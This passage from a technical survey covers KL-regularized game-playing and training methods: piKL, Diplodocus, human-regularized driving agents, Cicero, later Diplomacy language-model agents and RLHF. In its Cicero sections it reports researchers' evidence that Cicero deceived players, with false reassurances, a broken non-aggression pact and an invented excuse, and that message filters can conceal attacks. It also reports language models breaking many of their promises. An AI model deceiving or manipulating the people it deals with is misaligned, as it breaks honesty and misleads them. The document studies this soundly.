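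piKL-hedge has vanishing regret in penalized payoffs, so its play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of the penalized game. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) defines these equilibria for any number of players. *The Consensus Game* (2023), which applies piKL to text generation by language models, also relies on convergence to coarse correlated equilibria.

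This guarantee covers the players' joint play during the search, but not the policy that the program then uses. In the coordination game from the section on several equilibria, suppose a mediator flips a fair coin to decide whether to tell both players to choose A or both to choose B. The players always match and earn 1, while a player who always chose A or always chose B would earn only ½. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even with an entropy bonus. But each player's average policy chooses A and B with equal probability, so if both players use their averages independently, they match only half the time. The same problem applies to a Diplomacy agent, because it samples its own action without seeing what the other players draw.

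*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that the difficulty does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because the players' separate averages always form a Nash equilibrium, however correlated their joint play was.

Coarse correlated equilibria can also contain very poor play. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs games and no-regret algorithms in which every player chooses a strictly dominated action in every round, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Those algorithms are chosen adversarially, and piKL-hedge does not behave like them. A dominated action always has a lower average payoff than the action that dominates it, so piKL-hedge ends up making it less likely relative to that action than it is in the reference policy.

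The update formula implies that if the average payoffs ū(a) converge for all players, their policies converge to a KL-regularized equilibrium, in which each policy is a KL-regularized response to the others. This holds even with seven players, but no theorem shows that the averages converge in Diplomacy. If there are several such equilibria, the reference policy influences which one the search finds.

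Experiments with SearchBot suggest that individual turns of Diplomacy pose fairly little difficulty for regret matching. Gray and colleagues found that its average policies came close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-turn games. Combining policies from independent runs worked almost as well, so the runs apparently did not settle on incompatible conventions. These tests covered only the restricted list of actions and used search without a KL penalty.

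### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues compared piKL-hedge with unpenalized search and with imitation alone, all with the same networks. In one test, a single copy of each agent played against six copies of the imitation policy. In a second, they filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents: five older programs, the imitation policy, an agent using regret matching, and the agent under test. They ran this second test separately for each temperature.

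| Agent | Score against six imitation policies | Score in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 14.3% (break-even) | 7.9% |
| piKL-hedge, τ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| piKL-hedge, τ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| piKL-hedge, τ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| piKL-hedge, τ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| piKL-hedge, τ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 31.7% |
| Regret matching, no penalty | 46.2% | 31.3% |

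The pool scores for imitation and regret matching come from the run with piKL-hedge at τ = 0.001. For the search agents, standard errors are 1.4 to 1.7 points in the first column of scores and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

Jacob and colleagues also tested how well the agents predicted people's orders in 226 human games. At τ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted them about as accurately as the imitation policy and, by their calculation, scored 1.4 times as much. At τ = 0.001, it was less accurate than imitation but about 6% more accurate than unpenalized search, and it had the highest score in both tests. DORA matched only 29.1% of the human orders. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly predict people better than imitation alone at any temperature.

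### Why a mild penalty might raise the score

The penalty could make a Diplomacy agent stronger in three ways. Because the search applies the penalty to all seven players, it predicts more human-like actions for the opponents, and the agent responds better if those predictions are right. The penalty also favors familiar conventions when several arrangements of moves and supports are equally good. Finally, because the value network makes errors, the penalty may stop the search from abandoning a sound action for an unusual one over a tiny difference in estimated score. The experiments applied the penalty to every player at once, so they cannot separate these explanations.

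Results from the cooperative card game Hanabi support the idea that better forecasts matter. Jacob and colleagues added search to an imitation policy, and each player searched as if the partner followed the imitation policy. When both players searched without a penalty, this assumption was wrong, and they averaged 20.2 points out of 25. A mild penalty (τ = 0.5 on this scale of points) raised the average to 23.1. When only one player searched, the assumption was correct, and the same penalty added just 0.6 points. The penalty helped most when it made the partners more predictable to each other.

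The evidence from Diplomacy that piKL improves playing strength is less clear. Against six imitation policies, piKL-hedge at τ = 0.001 scored about 6 points higher than unpenalized search, a lead of roughly two and a half standard errors, and the scores rise and fall smoothly around that temperature. But these opponents follow exactly the policy that the penalty pulls the search toward, so piKL-hedge forecasts their play unusually well, and its success may not carry over to other opponents. An agent from Gray and colleagues that best-responded to their imitation policy scored 69.3% against six copies of that policy but only 11.1% against six SearchBots.

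The mixed pool is a fairer test, and piKL's lead over regret matching in it is 1.6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0, so chance could easily produce this gap. Jacob and colleagues also tried five temperatures, and the best of five will tend to look good partly by luck. At τ = 0.0001 the two agents tied, and at τ = 0.00001 regret matching was slightly ahead. The pool results show that a mild penalty makes play more human-like with no visible loss of strength, but they are too noisy to establish that it makes the agent stronger. All the opponents were programs, so the results also don't show how piKL would do in games with people.

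## Diplodocus: self-play training tied to human play

The piKL agent searches one turn ahead and then relies on a value network trained on human games. Self-play can train a value network on stronger play, but DORA, which was trained by self-play without human data, did badly among agents that played more like humans. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* introduces Diplodocus, a no-press Diplomacy agent trained with a KL penalty for diverging from human play throughout self-play. Cicero, which plays the full game with negotiation, later used a modified form of the method.

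### Why a human starting point was not enough

DORA trains two networks through self-play. A proposal network generates a short list of actions for each player, and a value network estimates every player's final score from a position. On each turn, DORA uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium among the listed actions. It then trains the value network toward the expected scores in that equilibrium and the proposal network toward the equilibrium policies.

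The networks learn nothing about a strong action that is never on the list. In one position from a two-player game, only two of Austria's more than 4 million valid actions threatened France. So DORA also searches for new actions during training. It takes likely actions, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and tests about 1,000 such variants. It adds the best variant to the list if that variant does clearly better than the current equilibrium policy.

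Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of this method, which stores values in a table and includes every legal action among its candidates, converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The actual agent beat top human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy, but it was far from a Nash equilibrium, since an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

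With seven players there is no such theorem, and DORA developed conventions of its own. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to fix this by starting self-play from networks trained on human games. They also kept the human imitation policy as the source of the action lists during training. After 50,000 training updates, one copy of the agent scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, where 14.3% is break-even. After 300,000 updates it scored 28.4%. When self-play also changed the action lists, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%. With nothing to keep the agent close to human play, more training made it worse against human-like opponents.

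### A population with different penalties

In piKL-hedge, the KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy ρ has the same weight τ for every player. DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL, after the paper's symbol λ for this weight) replaces the single weight with a probability distribution over weights. On each iteration of the search, every player draws a τ from the distribution and samples an action from the piKL-hedge policy for that τ. The player acts much like the imitation policy if τ is large and nearly maximizes its payoff if τ is tiny.

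A mixture of weights models human mistakes more plausibly than a single weight. Suppose people choose two moves equally often, but one lowers the final score by 0.1. A player at τ = 0.01 picks the worse move about once in 22,000 times. If players are equally likely to have a τ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, they pick it 6.7% of the time on average, almost entirely because of those at 0.1. Raising a single τ would also allow for such mistakes, but it would make every player more prone to them.

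Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. Each player has a type, here its τ, and the others know only the probability of each type. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each type's policy maximizes that type's penalized payoff against the opponents' policies, averaged over their types.

In the worked example, a zero-sum game with actions H and T, the reference policy plays H with probability 0.8, and each player is human-like (τ = 1) or payoff-driven (τ = 0.0001) with equal probability.

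| | Row's probability of H | Column's probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like type | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Payoff-driven type | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Average over types | 0.449 | 0.333 |

Row's average probability is above the Nash value of 1/3, so a payoff-driven Column always chooses T. Column's average probability is almost exactly 1/3, so both actions give Row about the same payoff. A human-like Row therefore has no reason to leave the reference policy, and a payoff-driven Row can mix the two actions.

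### What the theorems cover

The Diplodocus team prove two main results about DiL-piKL. The first is that, in any finite game with any number of players, each type's cumulative regret in penalized payoffs over T iterations grows at most in proportion to (log T)/τ. This bound is weak when τ is very small, but a learning rate of 1/√T limits the growth to order √T.

The second result is that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game use DiL-piKL, the current policies of all their types converge with probability 1 to the unique Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the penalized game. When each player has only one type, DiL-piKL is the same as piKL-hedge, so the theorem also strengthens the earlier result about piKL-hedge's average policies.

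Like the earlier convergence proofs for zero-sum games, this proof tracks the KL divergence from equilibrium and relies on the players' payoff terms cancelling. But here the players respond to their opponents' sampled actions, so the terms cancel only in expectation. The rest of the proof shows that the sampling errors average out.

The bound on the expected divergence for a type with weight τ falls roughly as (log T)/(τT) after T iterations. Diplodocus ran 256 iterations per search in training. At τ = 0.0001, the factor 1/(τT) is then 39, so the bound is too loose to be useful for that type even in a two-player game. In seven-player Diplomacy, only the regret theorem applies, not the convergence theorem, and as with piKL-hedge, low regret does not ensure that the players' separate policies form an equilibrium.

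### The training loop

The imitation policy comes from about 46,000 online games, and the team trained it only on the actions of the top half of rated players. Training starts with proposal and value networks copied from the imitation networks, and then repeats four steps:

1. The proposal network lists up to 50 actions for each player.
2. DiL-piKL searches among these actions, with every player's penalty pulling toward the imitation policy.
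3. The program picks a τ at random from the distribution and plays an action from the corresponding policy. It occasionally plays a random action from the list instead.
4. The program trains the value network toward the expected scores found by the search, and the proposal network toward the policy for a random τ.

The proposal and value networks change throughout training, but the reference policy and the distribution of τ stay fixed. DeepNash repeatedly replaced its reference policy to remove the bias toward that policy, but Diplodocus relies on this bias because its reference policy contains the human conventions.

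Choosing τ at random in steps 3 and 4 keeps both ordinary human actions and stronger ones on the lists. It also exposes the value network to positions that arise from both kinds of play. The network's estimates therefore reflect human-like continuations with fewer blunders than the imitation policy makes. This matters for stalemate lines, which are defensive positions that hold only if the defenders play accurately.

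The team trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low used τ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1.

### The agent's own policy

During games, both versions use the same search settings. DiL-piKL considers up to 30 actions per player and assigns equal probability to τ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for every player. The search produces a policy for each τ, and the agent plays the one for 0.0001. On the first turn, the search instead uses values from 0.01 to about 0.32, and the agent plays the policy for 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

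At τ = 0.0001 the penalty hardly matters. If one action is worth 0.001 more than another (a tenth of a percentage point of final score), its odds relative to the other are 22,000 times what they are under the imitation policy. Diplodocus therefore computes an approximate equilibrium for a mostly human-like population, but plays close to a best response to that population.

In the worked game, a payoff-driven Column does the same. A human-like Row plays H 80% of the time, so Column earns 0.6 per game by always playing T, whereas its Nash policy would lose 0.33. But a Row who knew Column's type would also play T and win 1 per game, three times the value of the game. Such a low-penalty policy relies on opponents not knowing which type they face. Seven copies of Diplodocus would not be in equilibrium either, because each copy's search would treat the others as more human-like than they are.

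A simpler approach is to train a best response to the imitation policy itself. The team built such an agent, BRBot, by training one player without a penalty while the other six followed the imitation policy. BRBot can learn to rely on blunders that the imitation policy makes more often than people do. In Diplodocus's search, the players with small τ avoid most of those blunders, so the agent has less chance to rely on them.

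### Scores against other programs

To compare agents, the team ran 1,000 games per agent, filling the seven seats at random from a pool of eight baseline programs plus the agent under test. All agents in the table use the same network architecture. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point.

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a KL penalty | 29% |
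| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a KL penalty | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from human networks, with human action lists | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from human networks | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Imitation only, with unpenalized search during play | 14% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

Diplodocus's lead over DNVI-NPU is about six standard errors, too large to be due to chance. But the choice of opponents may have favored Diplodocus, because five of the eight baseline programs also used DiL-piKL and so behaved much as its search predicted.

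The gain came mostly from combining DiL-piKL search with penalized training. DiL-piKL did little better than unpenalized search when the team added it to networks trained only by imitation, but it raised the score considerably when they used networks trained by penalized self-play.

### The tournament with people

The team then organized 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the participants knew that one player was a program but not which one. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid participants by the hour rather than by result.

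The team ranked the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games, using Elo ratings that adjust for opponents' strength and the country each player was assigned. Scores are shown with one standard error.

| Player | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
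| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored well above break-even and led DORA by more than two and a half standard errors. Their leads over BRBot and the best human players are too small to show conclusively that Diplodocus is better, as the team acknowledge. They conclude that it plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. The stronger evidence for preferring Diplodocus to BRBot comes from the pool of programs, where the gap was 10 points or more.

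To keep games short, the tournament was supposed to end each one at random from 1909 onward on the game's calendar, with probabilities that the players knew and the agents had trained with. In roughly the first 80 games, the contractor running the tournament ended games early more often than these probabilities called for. The team corrected this when they noticed it, but up to 40% of the results come from games that were shorter than the players had reason to expect.

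Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low, which one of them called "exceptional", but the third considered it "very weak" and preferred Diplodocus-High. One reviewer faulted DORA for repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack and for failing to allow for players who take revenge at their own expense.

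### Predicting human moves during training

The team also measured how often each proposal network's most likely action matched what a person had done in about 630 human games kept out of training. DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training continued, even though DNVI had started from the imitation policy. The penalty kept Diplodocus-High's match rate high while its score against six copies of HedgeBot rose substantially.

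*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found a similar pattern in Hanabi. Its agents began with an imitation policy and continued with self-play. With a penalty weight of 0 or 0.01, they ended far from the imitation policy, so a penalty that is too weak can fail in the same way as no penalty. With the larger weights, the KL divergence rose briefly at the start and then fell.

### Driving among recorded people

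Driving poses a similar problem, because drivers have their own destinations but share conventions. Two cars can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing in self-play favors the local rule. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) trained simulated drivers with human-regularized PPO (HR-PPO), which adds to PPO a KL penalty toward a reference policy learned from just 30 minutes of human driving.

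They had no human partners to test with, so they placed one simulated car among recorded cars, which follow their original paths whatever the simulated car does. The table covers 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training.

| Agent | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions among recorded drivers | Destinations reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
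| PPO | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

PPO's collision rate tripled when it drove among recorded human drivers instead of copies of itself, much as DORA did worse with players from outside its own population. HR-PPO's collision rate also rose, but only to about the level of the imitation policy's, and HR-PPO reached many more destinations than that policy did.

HR-PPO differs from Diplodocus in two ways. Its penalty is KL(ρ ‖ π), the direction found in tree search, which mainly penalizes a policy for giving low probability to actions that people take. More importantly, HR-PPO deploys the penalized policy itself, not a separate low-penalty policy that responds to a human-like population, so the reference policy influences the deployed agent much more directly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky leave open whether human data drawn from an equilibrium can guarantee that self-play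 ends near that equilibrium.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger reference, a large model trained to predict traffic. Its agents scored 0.741 for resemblance to recorded driving, compared with 0.716 for HR-PPO and 0.710 for plain PPO. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about a tenth as fast.

Chang and colleagues' experiments also show why a KL penalty works better than rewarding human-like actions alone. The penalty KL(π ‖ ρ) equals −Σ π(a) log ρ(a) − H(π), so minimizing it rewards actions that are likely under the reference model ρ and also adds an entropy bonus. When they rewarded only the log-probability of actions under the reference model, the agents' behaviour became less varied and the realism score was 0.69, compared with 0.73 with the KL penalty.

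Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, returned to small amounts of human data but trained for 20 billion steps. In scenes with recorded drivers, a reference policy based on 30 minutes of driving reduced the share in which the agent caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. More data brought little further improvement. With three hours of data, the remaining crashes were also milder: 2% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without the penalty.

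Better coordination does not explain all of these gains. The penalized agents also drove more slowly, averaging 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, which by itself could make crashes rarer and less severe. With 30 minutes of data, they left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so the share of trips completed without any accident hardly changed. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the penalized agents still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues tested only with recorded and rule-based drivers and leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

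## Cicero and later Diplomacy agents

Diplodocus plays without exchanging messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, November 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent that uses KL-regularized planning in the full game, where players negotiate in pairs and promises aren't binding. A planner much like the one in Diplodocus chooses the moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes messages to fit them. Incoming messages affect the planner through its reference policy, which depends on the conversation.

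### A reference policy that depends on the conversation

The reference policy is a network that predicts every player's orders from the board and the messages that one player has seen. If England writes that it will withdraw a fleet, the network gives that withdrawal a higher probability.

A network trained only by imitation is too easily swayed by other players' messages. The paper's supplement describes a position in which the network assigns 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy it to Belgium, which England never did, and the network assigns 85% probability to the Belgium convoy instead. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network treats them as evidence of one.

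Planning corrects this by also considering payoffs. Cicero uses DiL-piKL with six equally likely values of τ between 0.001 and 0.3, which it scales up when the position is uncertain. Suppose a message raises the reference probability of a move to 85%, but the move would lower the player's final score by 0.02 compared with the only alternative. Without the scaling, the average predicted probability of the move over the six values is 47%. A message therefore has less effect on Cicero's forecast when following through would hurt the sender, although Cicero does not try to detect lies directly.

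The payoffs come from a value network trained by self-play. Simulating conversations in every training game would have required too much computation, so Bakhtin and colleagues used a reference policy over the joint orders of all seven players. Allies in human games coordinate their orders partly by talking, and a joint policy preserves that coordination. In tests against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, an agent with this value network scored 55%, compared with 47% for one trained by Diplodocus's method. Among programs that chose their orders independently, it scored lower than the Diplodocus-trained agent, 22% compared with 26%.

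### One turn, from message to orders

In one example from the paper, Cicero plays France and has offered to end a fight with England. England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero then goes through these steps:

1. **List possible orders.** The program collects 35 sets of orders for each player. It ranks them with the reference policy, which takes England's reply into account.
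2. **Predict each player.** It runs 256 iterations of DiL-piKL between itself and each opponent in turn, using only the conversation those two share. Secret talks with England therefore do not affect how it expects Germany to respond. In the example, it predicts England's withdrawal with 85% probability.
3. **Combine the predictions.** It samples 1,000 combinations of the opponents' orders and gives more weight to those in which players seem to be coordinating.
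4. **Choose its own orders.** It picks the set a with the highest value of u(a) + 0.003 log ρ(a), where u(a) is the expected score and ρ is the reference policy. Here the fleet withdraws as agreed.
5. **Choose what to propose.** Among orders that England is likely to play and that a person might plausibly suggest, it picks the set that is best for Cicero.
6. **Write a message.** Cicero's planned orders and the orders it wants from England form an "intent", which guides the language model. Filters then reject unsuitable drafts. In the league games, the filters for nonsense alone rejected 53% of them.
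7. **Plan again.** Cicero repeats the planning after every message it sends or receives, and submits its latest plan when time runs out.

If England instead replies that it cannot trust Cicero, the planner predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks Edinburgh with the fleet. If England asks Cicero to vacate Kiel and Holland as well, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

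A full KL penalty includes an entropy bonus, but the formula in step 4 omits it, so Cicero chooses one set of orders with certainty. This makes it easier to keep messages consistent with moves, but the result is not a QRE or a KL-regularized equilibrium. Like Diplodocus, Cicero plays close to a best response to a forecast of human-like play. The convergence theorem for two-player zero-sum games does not cover Cicero's pairwise searches either, because the two players' interests are not strictly opposed.

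### Results in the online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous league on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Because Cicero's high score automatically lowers the opponents' average, the break-even score of 14.3% is a better comparison.

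Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. By average score alone, it ranked 10th of 83, but six of the nine players above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The players did not know that one of their opponents was a program, although the website had told users about its participation in AI research.

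Conversation made Cicero's orders fit better with those of other players. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often per game one player supported another's move and the other player actually made that move:

| Source of orders | Coordinated supports per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.6 |
| Cicero before any messages on that turn | 2.1 |
| Cicero after negotiation | 2.6 |
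| Human players | 3.5 |

The first two rows show the orders the programs would have given in the same league games, with everyone else's orders unchanged, so they do not show how the games would have gone without conversation.

### Keeping messages consistent with plans

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" by basing its messages on the orders it intended to play. Meta AI attributed part of Cicero's strength to "its use of honesty".

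Cicero's language model learned to follow a plan by training on human messages labelled with the moves they implied. A liar's actual moves would have been misleading labels, so a second model predicted what the players would do if the message were sincere. This second model was trained without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. The language model could therefore learn from a lie as if it were an honest description of a different plan. When Cicero later gives the model its real plan, the message should describe that plan.

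This method has several gaps:

- The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. The part of the intent that covers later turns comes from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year may have no plan behind it.
- An intent contains only moves. It does not control claims about friendship, other players or Cicero's life outside the game.
- The language model sometimes contradicts its intent. In a small test, the filter for this problem caught 65% of the contradictions.
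- When draft messages differ enough in their expected effect, another filter rejects the three worst of eight. It estimates how each draft would change the recipient's orders and whether that would help Cicero's plan. It can therefore conceal an attack without requiring any false statement.

### The dispute over deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero "engages in premeditated deception". In one game, Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It next promised to defend England if anyone invaded that sea, then told Germany that England believed the promise. In another case, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

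Replanning can turn a sincere promise into a false one. Suppose Cicero promises England peace, and people who make such a promise keep it nine times out of ten. In step 4, this gives keeping the promise an advantage of 0.003 × log 9, or 0.0066, which is less than one percentage point of final score. If Germany later offers help that makes an attack worth 0.015 more than peace, Cicero attacks. It would keep the peace only if the reference policy made peace at least about 150 times as likely as the attack. Cicero can warn England of the change, but it doesn't have to, and the filter for harmful messages discourages a warning.

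A stronger penalty would not necessarily make Cicero honest. The reference policy predicts what people do after a conversation, and people sometimes break their promises. With a very large weight on this policy, Cicero would choose the most common human response, even when that is betrayal. Human data also affects its predictions of other players. If it predicts that an ally will attack, as people in that position often do, attacking first becomes more attractive.

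Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero discussed the attack with Germany before reassuring England. The sequence of messages supports their argument, but a transcript does not show which orders the planner had chosen when Cicero wrote each message. The promise to defend England might have come from the imitated part of the intent or from an error by the language model. The girlfriend excuse is easier to explain, since people make such excuses and an intent doesn't cover phone calls.

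The disagreement is partly about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some goal other than truth, which does not require a plan to lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of its effect on other players, while accepting that its designers aimed for honesty. Under these definitions, Cicero could still count as deceptive even if a method keeps each message close to its current plan, because the other player can still form a false belief that helps Cicero win.

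### How much the conversation contributed

Meta AI (2022) announced Cicero as a breakthrough toward AI that had mastered negotiation and persuasion. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by separating Cicero's communication from its strategy. The first experiment ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Some could use ordinary language, some could send only messages about game actions, and some sent random messages from old games. The best kind of communication added only 0.2 supply centers more than random messages did, and the effect could easily have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers.

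Simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues also suggest that the content of messages matters little when programs play each other. One copy of Cicero without intents scored 14.5% against six normal copies, almost exactly an equal share among the seven players. Against six imitation agents, sending about four times as many messages raised Cicero's score from 32% to 50%, because those agents had learned to associate frequent messages with friendship. Neither experiment measures how much good messages help in games with people.

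Wongkamjan and colleagues then organized 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Copies held 59% of all seats, so they would have won about 14 games with no advantage. They also finished with more supply centers on average than people did when playing each of the seven countries, which is stronger evidence of their strategic skill.

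The participants knew they were playing against programs. They recorded their planned moves before negotiating, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could check whether a suggestion changed what a player did. The researchers also used software to find promises in messages and compare them with the final orders.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a detected broken promise | 0.8% | 1.5% |
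| Messages that recipients thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Suggestions that changed the recipient's moves | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did, yet people trusted it less and followed its advice half as often. This may be partly because they knew that programs were in the game. The figures for broken promises are rough, because only about half of the cases the detection software flagged were correct. The software also missed false offers of alliance, which are close to the behaviour that Park and colleagues criticized. The results are therefore compatible with their criticism, since Cicero could break fewer explicit promises than people do and still mislead its opponents in important moments.

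### Language-model agents after Cicero

*DipLLM* (2025) keeps an explicit reference policy, but only in training. Its training data comes from no-press games played by DipNet, an older network that imitates human players. It calculates the value of DipNet's orders using piKL-hedge, with DipNet as the reference policy, then trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model toward a target that combines these values with DipNet's probabilities. The published formula omits piKL's division by the temperature, so taken literally it adds an extra entropy bonus.

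The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so it doesn't have to compare every possible set of orders. The exact target for these unit-by-unit choices provably gives the same overall policy as the target for complete sets of orders. The trained network only approximates that target, and the equilibrium guarantee, like piKL's, covers only two-player zero-sum games.

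In a pool of programs playing without search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. DipLLM also won more than its break-even share of games against six copies of Cicero that did search. Its developers estimate that it needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but it relied on DipNet and an existing value function. None of these games allowed conversation, so they do not show that DipLLM is better at Diplomacy with conversation, which Meta built Cicero to play.

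General language models can play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave them a text description of the board, a list of legal moves and instructions for negotiating. The models play without a reference policy or KL penalty, so any knowledge of human conventions has to come from their earlier training or the prompt.

Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined survival time, supply centers and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, while the smallest models scored around 30. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models date from 2025, so the scores do not show what current ones can do.

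Prompts had a large effect on play. With more aggressive instructions, Mistral-Small ordered 24% of units to hold their position, down from 59%. In a separate test of four models, GPT-4o identified promises and judged whether the models had kept them. By this measure, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's, because Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken promises as a share of all messages.

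| Agent | Game | Reference policy | Opponents in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | With conversation | Used during play, based on the conversation | People |
| DipLLM | Without conversation | Used only to create the training target | Other Diplomacy programs |
| General models tested by Duffy and colleagues | With conversation | None | A small language model |

The later studies show that language models can play Diplomacy without a reference policy during the game. Neither tested its agents with people, so the studies do not show whether such models can cooperate with human players as well as Cicero did.

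## Language models trained with a KL penalty toward a reference model

Unlike Cicero, which uses its reference policy during play, most language models have one only during training, when developers reward good replies and penalize the model for diverging from an earlier version of itself. The formula for the best policy is the same as in games, but with a single model it describes an individual decision. It describes an equilibrium only if the reward depends on other policies and every policy satisfies the formula at once.

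### One model with a penalized reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model that gives each reply y a score r(y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), which is a logit response at temperature 1. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximizes, for each prompt,

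Σ π(y)r(y) − βKL(π ‖ ρ),

where ρ is the model before this stage of training. Papers on language models usually write β for the temperature. Developers of reasoning models often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, this changes only the source of r.

A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the solution without calculus. Define

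π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − βKL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only if π = π*. Training therefore amounts to minimizing the divergence from π*, as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats ρ as a prior belief about good replies and exp(r/β) as evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to much older work in statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

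Suppose a reply earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the reference model is correct 20% of the time. The optimal policy is correct 65% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. Correct replies keep their relative probabilities, so as β shrinks toward 0, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct replies. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective no longer depends on the reference model, so every policy that is always correct is equally good, including one that repeats a single correct reply.

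### Why this is not an equilibrium

In this derivation, each reply has a fixed reward, whereas an equilibrium requires the formula to hold for all players simultaneously. A model trained against a fixed reward or partner learns a KL-regularized response to that reward or partner, and may respond badly to a model it interacts with after deployment.

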